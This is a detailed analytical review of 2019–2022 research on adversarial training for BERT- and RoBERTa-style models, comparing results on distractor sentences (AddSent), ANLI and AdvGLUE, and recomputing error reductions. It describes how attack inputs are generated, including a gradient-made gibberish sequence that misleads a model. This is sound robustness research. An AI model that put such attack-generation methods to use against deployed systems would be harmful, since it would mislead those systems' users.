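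| Task | Size of BERT | Ordinary training | With adversarial training | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | base | 88.7 | 90.2 | 13% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | large | 91.4 | 92.2 | 9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | base | 76.9 | 78.9 | 9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | large | 81.9 | 83.7 | 10% |
| RACE | base | 66.4 | 68.3 | 6% |
| RACE | large | 70.5 | 72.4 | 6% |

For SQuAD 2.0, Yang and colleagues ran each version three times and reported the best run. They also automatically generated 8,000 extra unanswerable questions and added a loss term that penalised confident answers to unanswerable questions. BERT-large scored 84.4 with the extra questions alone, and 85.8 with the loss term and adversarial training as well.

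On SQuAD 1.1, the virtual variant did about as well as the standard one. Applying it only to the unlabelled SQuAD 2.0 questions still raised BERT-large's F1 from 91.4 to 91.9. Combining standard adversarial training with the virtual variant on unlabelled questions gave the best F1, 92.4. Yang and colleagues submitted this version for official testing, where it scored 92.6, and also chose it for the test on distractors.

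### The test on distractors

The F1 scores of BERT-large on the two sets, with the three yardsticks worked out, were:

| | AddSent | AddOneSent | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.0 | 71.1 | 91.4 |
| With both adversarial methods | 63.5 | 72.5 | 92.4 |
| Raw gain | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Gap to clean, before and after | 30.4, 28.9 | 20.3, 19.9 | |
| Error removed | 6.4% | 4.8% | 11.6% |

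Judged by raw gains in score, the defence carried over to both adversarial sets, and their scores moved closer to the score on ordinary questions. But it removed a larger share of the errors on ordinary questions than on questions with distractors. Yang and colleagues relied on this comparison when they called the relative improvements "mediocre" and attributed the higher adversarial scores largely to the model's better performance on ordinary questions.

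The paper reports a 13.2% reduction in clean error, which is slightly too high. The error fell from 8.6 to 7.6, and dividing the gain of 1.0 by the old error gives 11.6%. The 13.2% comes from dividing by the new error, although the paper correctly divides by the old one for AddSent and AddOneSent. After the correction, the clean reduction is still larger than the other two, but by a little less. To match 11.6%, the defence would have needed gains of about 4.5 points on AddSent and 3.4 on AddOneSent, roughly two points more than it achieved on each.

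The people Jia and Liang tested scored 89.2 on AddOneSent, nearly 17 points above the defended model, so the low figures can't be explained by the questions being too hard for anyone.

It is less clear that better ordinary reading accounts for most of the gain. Suppose the defence improved only ordinary reading, and distractors still lowered the model's score by the same proportion. Undefended BERT kept 66.7% of its clean score on AddSent. Keeping the same proportion of 92.4 would give 61.7, but the defended model scored 63.5. The same calculation for AddOneSent gives 71.9, against an actual score of 72.5. On this assumption, better ordinary reading explains more than half of the gain on AddOneSent but only about a quarter of the gain on AddSent. "Largely" may therefore be too strong for AddSent, although the unexplained part of the gain is under two points.

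### How far to trust the comparison

Differences this small could be partly chance. Jia and Liang built their test from 1,000 sampled questions, whereas the SQuAD 1.1 development set has 10,570. If we guess that the two versions of BERT got different results on 150 of the 1,000, the standard error of the gain would be about 1.2 points. The gain on AddSent would then be about two standard errors, and the gain on AddOneSent only slightly more than one. The shortfall of about two points against the clean error reduction would be similarly uncertain.

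Retraining the same model from a different random start also changes its scores. Yang and colleagues report that the gain on clean data was statistically significant, but they don't report how much the AddSent or AddOneSent scores varied over repeated runs.

The choice of model is another difficulty. The defended model combined two methods, and one of them used text that the undefended model never saw, including the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. The defended model had therefore trained on thousands of human-written near misses. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of these questions and found that the writer had swapped a name, number or date in 21% and used an antonym in 20%. AddSent changes its questions in the same two ways. It's hard to say whether the extra training helped. The virtual loss rewards a stable prediction even if it is the tempting wrong answer, so the training might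 even have reinforced the habit of matching on similar words.

A test of standard adversarial training alone would have been more informative. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test on a different model, whose scores rose by 3.5 points on AddSent and 3.8 on AddOneSent.

Yang and colleagues also compared their model with KAR, the reader that uses links between words from WordNet. KAR had a lower clean score but the smallest gaps. The comparison mixed two kinds of clean score under the heading "Test". The figures for BERT, 91.4 and 92.4, match its development scores, while KAR's 83.5 comes from the secret test set. AddSent and AddOneSent use development questions, so the development score is the right one to compare with. Wang and Jiang give it as 84.9, which widens KAR's gaps:

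| | Clean (development) | Gap on AddSent | Gap on AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAR | 84.9 | 24.8 | 12.6 |
| BERT | 91.4 | 30.4 | 20.3 |
| BERT with both adversarial methods | 92.4 | 28.9 | 19.9 |

KAR still has the smallest gaps. On AddOneSent it scored 72.3, almost equal to the defended BERT's 72.5, although it was much worse at ordinary questions. This makes it plausible that knowledge about words helps in a way that perturbed vectors do not, but KAR and BERT differ in almost every part of their design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of WordNet.

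The gap is also a poor way to rank models with very different clean scores, because a model with a low clean score has fewer points to lose. Jia and Liang's logistic regression baseline scored 50.4 on clean questions and 23.2 on AddSent. Its gap of 27.2 is smaller than the defended BERT's, but that does not make it the better defence.

The defended model gained a little on AddSent and possibly on AddOneSent, but showed no sign of special protection against distractors. It still lost almost 29 points on AddSent. Wang and Bansal's much older reading-comprehension model had scored about 77 on the same attack, though only after training on similar distractors.

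Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that adversarial training "helps little" against such examples, which fits the scores. In their conclusion, they write that it "cannot defend" against them, which is a stronger claim than one model and two small test sets can support.

### Where the training helped most

Yang and colleagues looked at rare words to find out where the ordinary gains came from. These words seldom appear in training, so a model's vectors for them may be poor, and shifting the vectors might improve them. They counted the 10,000 least frequent words in the SQuAD 2.0 training set as rare, and grouped the development questions by the share of rare words in the question and passage. They then averaged F1 over three BERT-large models with adversarial training and over three without, all of which used the extra unanswerable questions.

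| Share of rare words | Without | With | Gain | Gain on answerable questions | Gain on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 85.4 | 86.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 1–2% | 85.0 | 86.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2–3% | 84.1 | 85.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3–5% | 83.9 | 85.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Over 5% | 82.4 | 84.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The gain was largest for texts with the most rare words, and this trend was much clearer for unanswerable questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can often find an answer from the words around a match, but has to take account of the whole passage, including the rare words, to decide that there is no answer.

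People wrote the unanswerable questions to look answerable, so the questions resemble human-crafted adversarial examples, although the writers had no model to test them on. They are also harder for models than machine-made ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a reading-comprehension model on unanswerable questions made with AddSent's word-swapping rules, and it scored 89.6 F1 on questions of the same kind. When trained and tested on human-written ones instead, it scored 67.6.

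Averaged over the groups in the table, Yang and colleagues' training removed about 11% of the error on unanswerable questions and 7% on answerable ones. The AddSent result was the reverse, with the defence doing relatively better on ordinary questions.

This should not count as carrying over, though, because the models had trained on tens of thousands of labelled questions of the same kind. The defended models probably also used the loss term against confident answers to unanswerable questions. The labels in Yang and colleagues' table are inconsistent on this point, but the defended models' average score of about 85.7 is higher than the best run without that term, which scored 85.4.

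The pattern with rare words had appeared before. Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, shifted word and character vectors in a model that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Accuracy on French words that occurred one to ten times in training rose from 94.05% to 94.88%, while accuracy on those that occurred more than a hundred times rose from 98.43% to 98.50%. For words that never occurred in training, accuracy rose slightly in French and fell slightly in English. Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that the method helps a model learn from a few examples of a word but can't make up for having none.

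The weak result on distractors is easier to understand if better vectors for rare words account for much of the benefit. An AddSent sentence often misleads a model by replacing one word with another, such as "domestic" with "foreign", and the model has usually seen both words many times.

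## Results that pointed the other way, 2020 to 2021

The negative result of 2019 came from a single BERT-large model. Over the next two years, three other groups trained models on perturbations and reported gains of more than five points on AddSent, and Yang and colleagues themselves reported a gain of five points on a different model. All of these gains came without AddSent-style distractors in training, so they bear on whether the defences carry over to human-crafted examples.

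### ALUM: perturbations during pre-training

BERT's pre-training consists of guessing hidden words in unlabelled text; further training on a task such as SQuAD is fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues had shifted word vectors only during fine-tuning. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, shifted them during pre-training as well. Their method, ALUM, minimises

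$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, l\big(f(x;\theta),\, y\big) + \alpha \max_{\delta}\; l\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, f(x;\theta)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the virtual adversarial loss, which makes the predictions smooth, meaning that they change little when the vectors shift by $\delta$. The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight smoothness gets.

Liu and colleagues preferred the virtual variant for pre-training because a hidden word can have more than one acceptable answer. If the hidden word in "the film was ___" was "good", "great" would fit just as well. Standard adversarial training would train the model to predict "good" under every shift, while the virtual variant only trains it to keep its current prediction. They found that pre-training benefited from a large $\alpha$, and used 10 there and 1 for fine-tuning. They found $\delta$ by taking one gradient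 step from a tiny random shift, and let no number move by more than 0.00001.

Adversarial steps are slower than ordinary ones, so Liu and colleagues used them only for the second half of a million steps. They also pre-trained a control model for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which took about as long as ALUM. They then fine-tuned all the models on SQuAD in the ordinary way, without shifting any vectors. The F1 scores were:

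| Pre-training of BERT-base | AddSent | AddOneSent | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0 | 64.8 | 88.5 |
| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 56.2 | 65.7 | 89.6 |
| ALUM | 60.4 | 69.8 | 90.8 |

Compared with ordinary BERT-base, ALUM gained 6.4 points on AddSent and 5.0 on AddOneSent, far more than the gains of 2.5 and 1.4 points in 2019. But ALUM also raised the clean score by 2.3 points, which cut the clean error by 20%, while the error on each adversarial set fell by only about 14%. By the reasoning Yang and colleagues applied to their own model, ALUM would also count mainly as a general improvement in reading.

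The control model shows that longer ordinary pre-training accounted for 2.2 of the 6.4 points on AddSent. Measured against the control, ALUM removed 10% of the error on AddSent and 12% on both AddOneSent and clean questions, so it helped about equally on all three. Liu and colleagues emphasise that ALUM narrows the gap between ordinary and adversarial scores. It does so even relative to the control, reducing the AddSent gap from 33.4 to 30.4 points.

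They also continued the pre-training of RoBERTa-large, which has the same design as BERT but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text. Another 100,000 steps with ALUM raised its F1 from 72.3 to 75.5 on AddSent and from 79.3 to 81.4 on AddOneSent. The paper reports the first gain as 3.4 points of F1, but it seems to have swapped the F1 and exact-match columns for this model. Its "exact match" scores are higher than its "F1" scores, which is impossible because every exact match also gets full F1.

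### PQAT: separate shifts for passage and question

Yang and colleagues returned to the question in 2021 with RoBERTa-base and PQAT, a new method designed for reading comprehension. If the word "rock" occurs five times in a passage about geology, standard embedding-space training can shift each occurrence in a different direction, as if they were unrelated. It also doesn't distinguish between "rock" in the question, which helps define what the model should look for, and "rock" in the passage, where the model looks for it.

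PQAT keeps two tables of shifts, $P$ for passages and $Q$ for questions, each with one row for every word in the vocabulary. If $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word $w_i$, the model trains on

$$z_i = \begin{cases} x_i + P[w_i] & \text{if the word is in the passage,}\\ x_i + Q[w_i] & \text{if it is in the question.}\end{cases}$$

Every "rock" in a passage therefore gets the same shift, and every "rock" in a question gets another. The method takes two gradient steps for each batch. On SQuAD, each step moves a word's row by 2% of the length of that word's vector, in the direction that raises the loss. The 2019 method could concentrate most of its shift on a few words, but here each word has its own limit. The tables carry over between batches, so each word's shift builds on those from earlier passages. Yang and colleagues discard both tables after training, so the finished model is no larger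 or slower than before.

They compared PQAT with ordinary training and with standard embedding-space training, averaging each F1 score over four runs:

| Training of RoBERTa-base | AddSent | AddOneSent | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7 | 68.8 | 91.5 |
| Standard adversarial training | 63.2 | 72.6 | 92.1 |
| PQAT | 64.7 | 73.6 | 92.3 |

The paper says that standard adversarial training improved robustness "by about 5%", but its scores show gains of 3.5 and 3.8 points. Five points is roughly what PQAT gained over ordinary training.

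By the strictest measure, the result is the opposite of the 2019 result. PQAT removed 12% of the error on AddSent and 15% on AddOneSent, but only 9% of the clean error. Standard adversarial training removed 9%, 12% and 7% respectively. The 2019 model's results were hard to interpret because it had trained on thousands of unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, but the training here used none.

Yang and colleagues didn't investigate why PQAT did better on distractors than standard training did. PQAT also did better on ordinary questions, and the extra gains on the adversarial sets were only 1.5 and 1.0 points.

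### Turning perturbations into words

In *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) used gradients to produce actual words and trained on them.

They insert a sequence of up to ten new vectors between two sentences of a passage. Each one is a mixture of the vectors $v_j$ of real words,

$$e'_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j,$$

with positive weights that add up to 1. The words come from a list of at most 200, mainly words related to the question and passage. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights, for up to 200 steps, to make the model place its answer inside the inserted sequence and lose confidence in the true answer. A further term pushes the sequence towards or away from the wording of the question and the answer sentence, chosen at random, so that the examples vary.

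At the end, the method replaces each mixture with its highest-weighted word. For a question about combustion, one model's sequence became "exactly player maybe are burnt tend think exactly off best burnt", and the model answered "burnt". Liu and colleagues add passages like this to the training data, retrain the model, and generate new sequences against it, for up to five rounds.

They tested the result on AddSent, on the nonsense strings of AddAny, and on three sets of their own. AddAnyExtend builds nonsense strings from a larger vocabulary. AddAnsCtx repeats the sentence that contains the answer, with the answer removed. AddNegAns adds a sentence stating that something else is *not* the answer. For BERT-base, they also tried training on AddSentDiverse, the varied distractors of Wang and Bansal. The F1 scores were:

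| Added to the training data | Clean | AddSent | AddAny | AddAnyExtend | AddAnsCtx | AddNegAns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 74.4 | 69.9 |
| Gradient-made text | 87.9 | 57.2 | 83.5 | 70.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| AddSentDiverse | 88.3 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 61.2 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| Both | 87.8 | 81.7 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

Training on gradient-generated text removed 68% of the error on AddAny but only 15% on AddSent. One would expect this if the model had mostly learned to ignore gibberish, since AddAny strings look like the training examples and AddSent sentences are grammatical. Still, the 7.3-point gain on AddSent is good evidence that the defence carried over. The clean score fell slightly, so better ordinary reading can't explain the gain.

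The gain is small compared with the 30 points from AddSentDiverse, which imitates AddSent directly. Liu and colleagues argue that their method is more general. On the three sets that neither kind of training targeted, training on gradient-made text raised F1 by an average of 4.7 points across four models, compared with 1.7 for AddSentDiverse. But most of that advantage comes from AddAnyExtend, where the added text is also gibberish. On AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns, where the added sentences follow human-designed rules, the average gains were only 0.9 and 2.0 points.

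### FreeLB and InfoBERT

Later papers most often compared their methods with FreeLB, a form of embedding-space training for fine-tuning. *FreeLB* (2019) aimed to improve scores on ordinary language tasks rather than security. The method takes several projected-gradient steps on the word vectors of each batch. One backward pass can supply gradients for both the vectors and the model's parameters, so FreeLB collects the parameter gradients at every step instead of using only the last one. The model learns from several shifts of each example with little extra computation.

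Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, tested FreeLB on distractors alongside a method of their own. InfoBERT adds two terms to the training objective, both based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. Let $X_i$ be the $i$-th word, $T_i$ the vector that represents it, $Y$ the correct label and $Z$ the vector that summarises the whole input. For an input of $n$ words, from which the method selects a set $S$, InfoBERT maximises

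$$I(Y;T) - \beta n B + \alpha A, \qquad \text{where } B = \sum_{i} I(X_i;T_i) \text{ and } A = \sum_{i \in S} I(T_i;Z).$$

The first term is the usual objective of predicting the label. The second, the information bottleneck, penalises each word's vector for holding more information about the exact word than the task needs, which should reduce the effect of swapping in a synonym. For the third, InfoBERT ranks the words by the size of their loss gradients. It skips the words with the largest gradients, which an attacker could exploit most easily, and those with the smallest, such as punctuation, which carry little information. It ties the summary vector more closely to the words in between, for example those from the 50th to the 80th percentile. InfoBERT therefore uses gradients to choose words but doesn't have to train on shifted vectors, although one can combine it with FreeLB.

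Wang and colleagues designed the method mainly with word substitutions in mind, so a distractor sentence is a fair test of whether it carries over. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on ordinary SQuAD questions only:

| Training of RoBERTa-large | AddSent | AddOneSent | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.9 | 80.6 | 93.5 |
| FreeLB | 76.3 | 82.3 | 93.8 |
| InfoBERT | 78.5 | 84.6 | 93.5 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 78.0 | 83.6 | 93.7 |

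InfoBERT cut the error on each adversarial set by about 21% without changing the clean score. Among the defences that never trained on inserted text, this is the clearest case of protection specifically against distractors. Adding FreeLB made the adversarial scores slightly worse, so training on shifted vectors did not produce the gain.

### Why the AddSent verdicts differ

The AddSent results, with the share of error removed rounded to whole percentages, compare as follows:

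| Defence and base model | AddSent, before and after | Gain | Gap to clean, before and after | AddSent error removed | Clean error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 model, BERT-large | 61.0, 63.5 | 2.5 | 30.4, 28.9 | 6% | 12% |
| ALUM, BERT-base | 54.0, 60.4 | 6.4 | 34.5, 30.4 | 14% | 20% |
| ALUM, against the longer-trained BERT-base | 56.2, 60.4 | 4.2 | 33.4, 30.4 | 10% | 12% |
| Standard training, RoBERTa-base | 59.7, 63.2 | 3.5 | 31.8, 28.9 | 9% | 7% |
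| PQAT, RoBERTa-base | 59.7, 64.7 | 5.0 | 31.8, 27.6 | 12% | 9% |
| Gradient-made text, BERT-base | 49.9, 57.2 | 7.3 | 38.5, 30.7 | 15% | −4% |
| Gradient-made text, BERT-large | 60.2, 63.1 | 2.9 | 30.4, 27.3 | 7% | −2% |
| FreeLB, RoBERTa-large | 72.9, 76.3 | 3.4 | 20.6, 17.5 | 13% | 5% |
| InfoBERT, RoBERTa-large | 72.9, 78.5 | 5.6 | 20.6, 15.0 | 21% | 0% |

Every defence raised the AddSent score and narrowed the gap, including the one that Yang and colleagues judged a failure. Only error reduction separates them. If the 2020 papers had used that measure, ALUM's result would have looked much like the one from 2019. Yang and colleagues might likewise have called their defence a modest success if they had looked only at raw gains. Much of the disagreement over ALUM is therefore about what to measure.

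Error reduction also depends on the strength of the base model. The human score on SQuAD is about 91 F1, largely because people disagree about exactly which words make up an answer. Undefended RoBERTa-large already scores 93.5, so much of its remaining error on ordinary questions is probably impossible to remove, and almost any defence will seem to reduce error more on AddSent. BERT-base started at 88.5 and had more room to improve on ordinary questions. This difference makes ALUM look worse, and FreeLB and InfoBERT better, than they would if all three used the same base model.

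Yang and colleagues got opposite results in 2019 and 2021. The undefended models in the two experiments had almost the same clean scores, 91.4 and 91.5, and were within 2.3 points of each other on the adversarial sets. The later experiment used a different model, two gradient steps instead of one, no virtual training, and an average over four runs. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which of them, if any, explains the opposite results.

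The base model is the most plausible of the four explanations. Liu and colleagues applied their gradient-made text to several models, and the gain on AddSent was 7.3 points for BERT-base, 6.0 for ERNIE 2.0, 2.9 for BERT-large and 1.2 for an older model, QANet. The same defence can therefore look strong or weak depending on the model. BERT-large had also gained little from shifted vectors in 2019.

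Chance may explain some of the remaining difference. On AddSent, the 2019 model gained about two points less than it needed to match its clean error reduction, while the standard training of 2021 gained only 0.7 points more than it needed, and PQAT 1.2 more. Differences this small are close to the test's sampling error, and averaging over four runs does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. Baselines also vary between papers. Undefended BERT-base scored 49.9 on AddSent in one paper and 54.0 in another, although its clean scores differed by only 0.1. Different training settings could cause this, as could different ways of scoring AddSent's several versions of each question. Gains measured within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

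There is less reason to think that the training stage matters. Using ALUM in pre-training raised RoBERTa-large's scores by 3.2 points on AddSent and 2.1 on AddOneSent, while using FreeLB in fine-tuning raised them by 3.4 and 1.7. The baselines differed slightly between the two papers, but the gains were about the same.

These results show that "cannot defend" is too strong a description of training on perturbations. In most of the later experiments, it raised AddSent scores by three to seven points, and in several the improvement was larger than better ordinary reading would explain. The protection is still weak, since the best model in the table scores 15 points lower on AddSent than on clean questions.

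### Inference problems that people wrote

ANLI is a harder test than distractor sentences, because people wrote its problems freely to fool a model. The task is to decide whether one piece of text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing is right about 33% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained models in two ways. In the first, the models saw only ordinary inference problems, which makes ANLI a test of carrying over. Accuracy on the ANLI test problems was:

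| Model and training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, ordinary | 49.2 | 27.6 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | 48.1 | 30.4 | 26.3 | 34.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, InfoBERT | 47.3 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 36.2 |
| BERT-large, ordinary | 21.8 | 28.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 |
| BERT-large, FreeLB | 22.2 | 28.5 | 30.8 | 27.4 |
| BERT-large, InfoBERT | 26.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 28.7 |

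FreeLB gained about one point and InfoBERT two or three. Even the best model was only three points above guessing.

The pattern across rounds also suggests that InfoBERT's gains may reflect attack transferability more than a defence. People wrote the first round against a BERT model and the later rounds against RoBERTa models. InfoBERT helped BERT most in round 1, and it helped RoBERTa only in rounds 2 and 3. In those rounds, each undefended model scored furthest below the 33% expected from guessing, because the writers had kept examples that fooled a similar model. Any change that makes a model less like the writers' target could bring its score back towards 33%, even if the model understands the problems no better.

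The same confusion appears in Wang and colleagues' results for TextFooler, the automatic word-substitution attack. They altered inference problems to fool undefended BERT-large, then tested other models on the same examples. On one set, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy from 0% to 46.6%, but undefended RoBERTa scored 56.6%. On problems altered to fool RoBERTa instead, FreeLB raised BERT's accuracy only from 44.9% to 50.5%, which is probably a better estimate of what the defence contributed.

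In the second setting, the models also trained on ANLI's training problems. RoBERTa-large then scored 53.7% with ordinary training, 56.2% with FreeLB and 58.3% with InfoBERT and FreeLB combined. Wang and colleagues took the scores for ALUM (57.0%) and SMART (57.1%) from earlier papers. SMART, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2019, penalises changes in the model's prediction under small shifts, as ALUM does, and also limits how far each update can move the model. These figures don't test whether the defences carry over to human-written attacks, because every model had trained on thousands of such attacks from the same collection. The size of the gains also depends on the baseline. ALUM's reported gain of 7.3 points over RoBERTa-large used an earlier paper's score of 49.7% for the undefended model. Against the 53.7% that Wang and colleagues measured, the gain is 3.3 points.

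### AdvGLUE: scores by type of attack

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) combined automatic and human-crafted attacks in one benchmark, AdvGLUE, which covers sentiment, paraphrase and inference tasks. The team, whose lead researcher also led the InfoBERT work, trained every model on ordinary data only, then compared RoBERTa-large with and without three of the defences.

Their human-crafted examples come from four places. CheckList uses templates that test the order of events and negation. For instance, a passage says that Tony and Marilyn were both executives and that Marilyn is now an assistant, and the model must decide whether this answers a question about Tony's profession. StressTest uses templates that require reasoning about numbers. The others are samples of ANLI and of the AddSent and AddOneSent distractors. Accuracy by type of attack, with the five word-level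 attacks averaged, was:

| Attack (number of examples) | Ordinary | SMART | FreeLB | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level (2,546) | 56.0 | 62.0 | 52.3 | 55.4 |
| Changed sentence structure (672) | 50.5 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 44.6 |
| Irrelevant additions (1,013) | 41.9 | 40.1 | 37.7 | 31.5 |
| CheckList (303) | 37.8 | 39.3 | 66.9 | 34.3 |
| StressTest (194) | 28.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 42.3 |
| ANLI (193) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 29.0 | 14.5 |
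| AddSent and AddOneSent (57) | 35.1 | 31.6 | 64.9 | 43.9 |

SMART improved accuracy by six points on word-level attacks but made almost no difference on human-crafted examples, as we would expect if such defences do not carry over. Even the six-point gain may overstate SMART's benefit, because Wang and colleagues kept only word-level examples that fooled undefended BERT and RoBERTa models. With BERT-large as the base model, SMART lowered accuracy on all four human-crafted sets.

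FreeLB, by contrast, lost ground on word-level attacks, which are much closer to the shifted embeddings it trains on, but gained 29 points on CheckList, 12 on ANLI and 30 on the distractors. If these gains were all real, they would be the strongest evidence in this period that embedding-space training protects against human-crafted examples.

At least two of FreeLB's gains on human-crafted examples are doubtful. AdvGLUE pairs each distractor sentence with its question, and the model must decide whether the sentence answers it. The correct label is "not answered" in all 57 cases, so a model that gave this label more often would score higher. On ANLI, FreeLB's 29% is still below guessing. With FreeLB, accuracy on AdvGLUE's main inference task fell from 50.8% to 31.6% on one half of the test and from 39.6% to 27.6% on the other, so its higher ANLI score is hard to interpret as better inference.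 The CheckList gain is harder to dismiss because it covers three tasks and 303 examples, but FreeLB did worse on StressTest, the other set built from templates.

The irrelevant additions deserve more attention than Wang and colleagues give them. People designed the rules that produce them, such as adding a random web address or repeating "and true is true" at the end of a sentence. The additions are therefore human-crafted in the same sense as AddSent, although nobody corrected the individual examples and Wang and colleagues class them separately, as sentence-level attacks. They also form by far the largest set that people designed, and all three defences lowered accuracy on it, InfoBERT by ten points.

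InfoBERT's strong result on AddSent did not extend to the rest of the benchmark. Its average over the AdvGLUE tasks was 46.0, compared with 50.2 for undefended RoBERTa-large, 50.5 for FreeLB and 53.7 for SMART. Changing the base model made a bigger difference than any of these defences: DeBERTa-large, a newer model of the same general type, averaged 60.9 with no defence.

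## Explanations offered for the gap, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2021, training on perturbations usually brought small gains on distractor sentences and inconsistent gains on other human-crafted examples. Yang and colleagues offered little explanation, remarking only that adversarial training has a different purpose from defending against examples made with human knowledge. Three more specific possible explanations are that human edits are too large for the training to cover, that the training encourages the wrong behaviour, and that people attack in ways that programs don't. Each can be at least partly checked against measurements.

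### How far a new word moves the input

The 2019 training shifted each input by 1% of its length, treating all the word vectors as one long vector. A rough calculation shows how this compares with changing a word. Suppose that every word vector has the same length, and that someone replaces a share $f$ of the words with others whose cosine similarity to the originals is $c$. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Each replaced vector then moves by $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times its length, and the whole input moves by

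$$\sqrt{2f(1-c)}$$

times its own length. Swapping one word in 400 for an unrelated word, with $c = 0$, gives $\sqrt{2/400}$, or about 7%. For near-synonyms, a similarity of 0.8 is a reasonable guess, since Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, used this as their minimum when choosing synonyms.

| Change to a 400-word input | Distance moved, as a share of the input's length |
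|---|---|
| Shift used in the 2019 training | 1% |
| One word replaced by a near-synonym | 3% |
| One word replaced by an unrelated word | 7% |
| Ten-word sentence added at the end | 16% |
| Ten-word sentence added at the start | about 140% |

The figure for a sentence added at the end is calculated with the empty positions after the text set to zero. A sentence added at the start moves the input much further because it shifts every later word, so almost every position holds a different word.

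These figures are approximate, because real word vectors differ in length and their similarities depend on the model. Assuming 400 words favours the defence, since that is close to the maximum of 416 in the 2019 experiment. Swapping one word for an unrelated one moves a 100-word input by 14%. Even with 400 words, a swap would stay within the 1% bound only if the two words had a similarity of at least 0.98. The training therefore covered almost no real edits, and any protection against them had to extend beyond the bound.

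With images, protection often stops near the largest change used in training. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that a digit classifier trained against pixel changes of up to 0.3 has very little robustness to changes of up to 0.4. But that test searches for the worst change within the larger limit, while AddSent chooses among a few sentences that follow a fixed rule. A model could therefore fail that test and still do better on AddSent's distractors.

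Distance is also a poor guide to how much a defence helps. In ALUM's pre-training, Liu and colleagues shifted each number in a word vector by at most 0.00001. A BERT-base word vector has 768 numbers, so the whole vector could move by at most about 0.0003. Assuming a vector length of about 1, that is at most 0.03% of the length, roughly a thirty-sixth of the 2019 bound. Yet ALUM gained more on AddSent. This counts against the idea that a defence helps in proportion to how much of the distance it covers, but it doesn't show that smaller shifts are better, because the two experiments differed in other ways, including the stage at which they applied the shifts.

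The measure doesn't predict very well how difficult distractors are either. It puts a sentence at the start about nine times further away than the same sentence at the end, but Wang and Bansal's undefended model scored almost the same on both, 41.5 and 42.5 F1. Distance explains why the training gives no guarantee against distractors, but we can't use it to predict whether the training will help.

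### Keeping an answer when it should change

Training on perturbations rewards a model for keeping its answer when its input is perturbed, but to reject a distractor, the model has to notice a difference. If the training makes the model pay less attention to differences in general, it could fail to help the model reject distractors, or even make it worse at rejecting them.

Researchers first studied this possibility with images. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked at inputs altered so that the right answer changes but the model's answer doesn't. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples, and the fault they expose is overstability. An extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No attack can change its prediction, so it is perfectly robust in the usual sense,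 but it is wrong about every input that belongs to another class.

The two faults can occur together, though. Jacobsen and colleagues used an artificial task from *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), in which a classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier they studied measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the point's 500 coordinates. It is almost always right on ordinary points. But an attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, shifting some of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier places it on the inner sphere. The attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ignored coordinates, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

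One blind spot therefore causes both kinds of error. AddSent resembles the attack on the outer sphere, because a model that misses the difference between NBC and ABC changes an answer it should have kept. Training that removed the blind spot would help against both kinds of attack, whereas training that only made the model's output more stable might help against one and make the model more vulnerable to the other.

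### Measurements on handwritten digits

Jacobsen and colleagues then tested defended models on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each image, their program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the original to resemble that image. One version of the attack changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 on average. Forty people labelled the altered images, and in 55 of 100 most of them saw a different digit from the original.

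On the images that people now labelled differently, the undefended model gave the new label 54% of the time. Five defended models did so between 27% and 58% of the time, two of them slightly more often than the undefended one. A year later Tramèr and colleagues, largely the same team, reported the same five scores but 80% for the undefended model. The conclusion that all the defences made models worse on this attack therefore depends on which undefended model is used for comparison.

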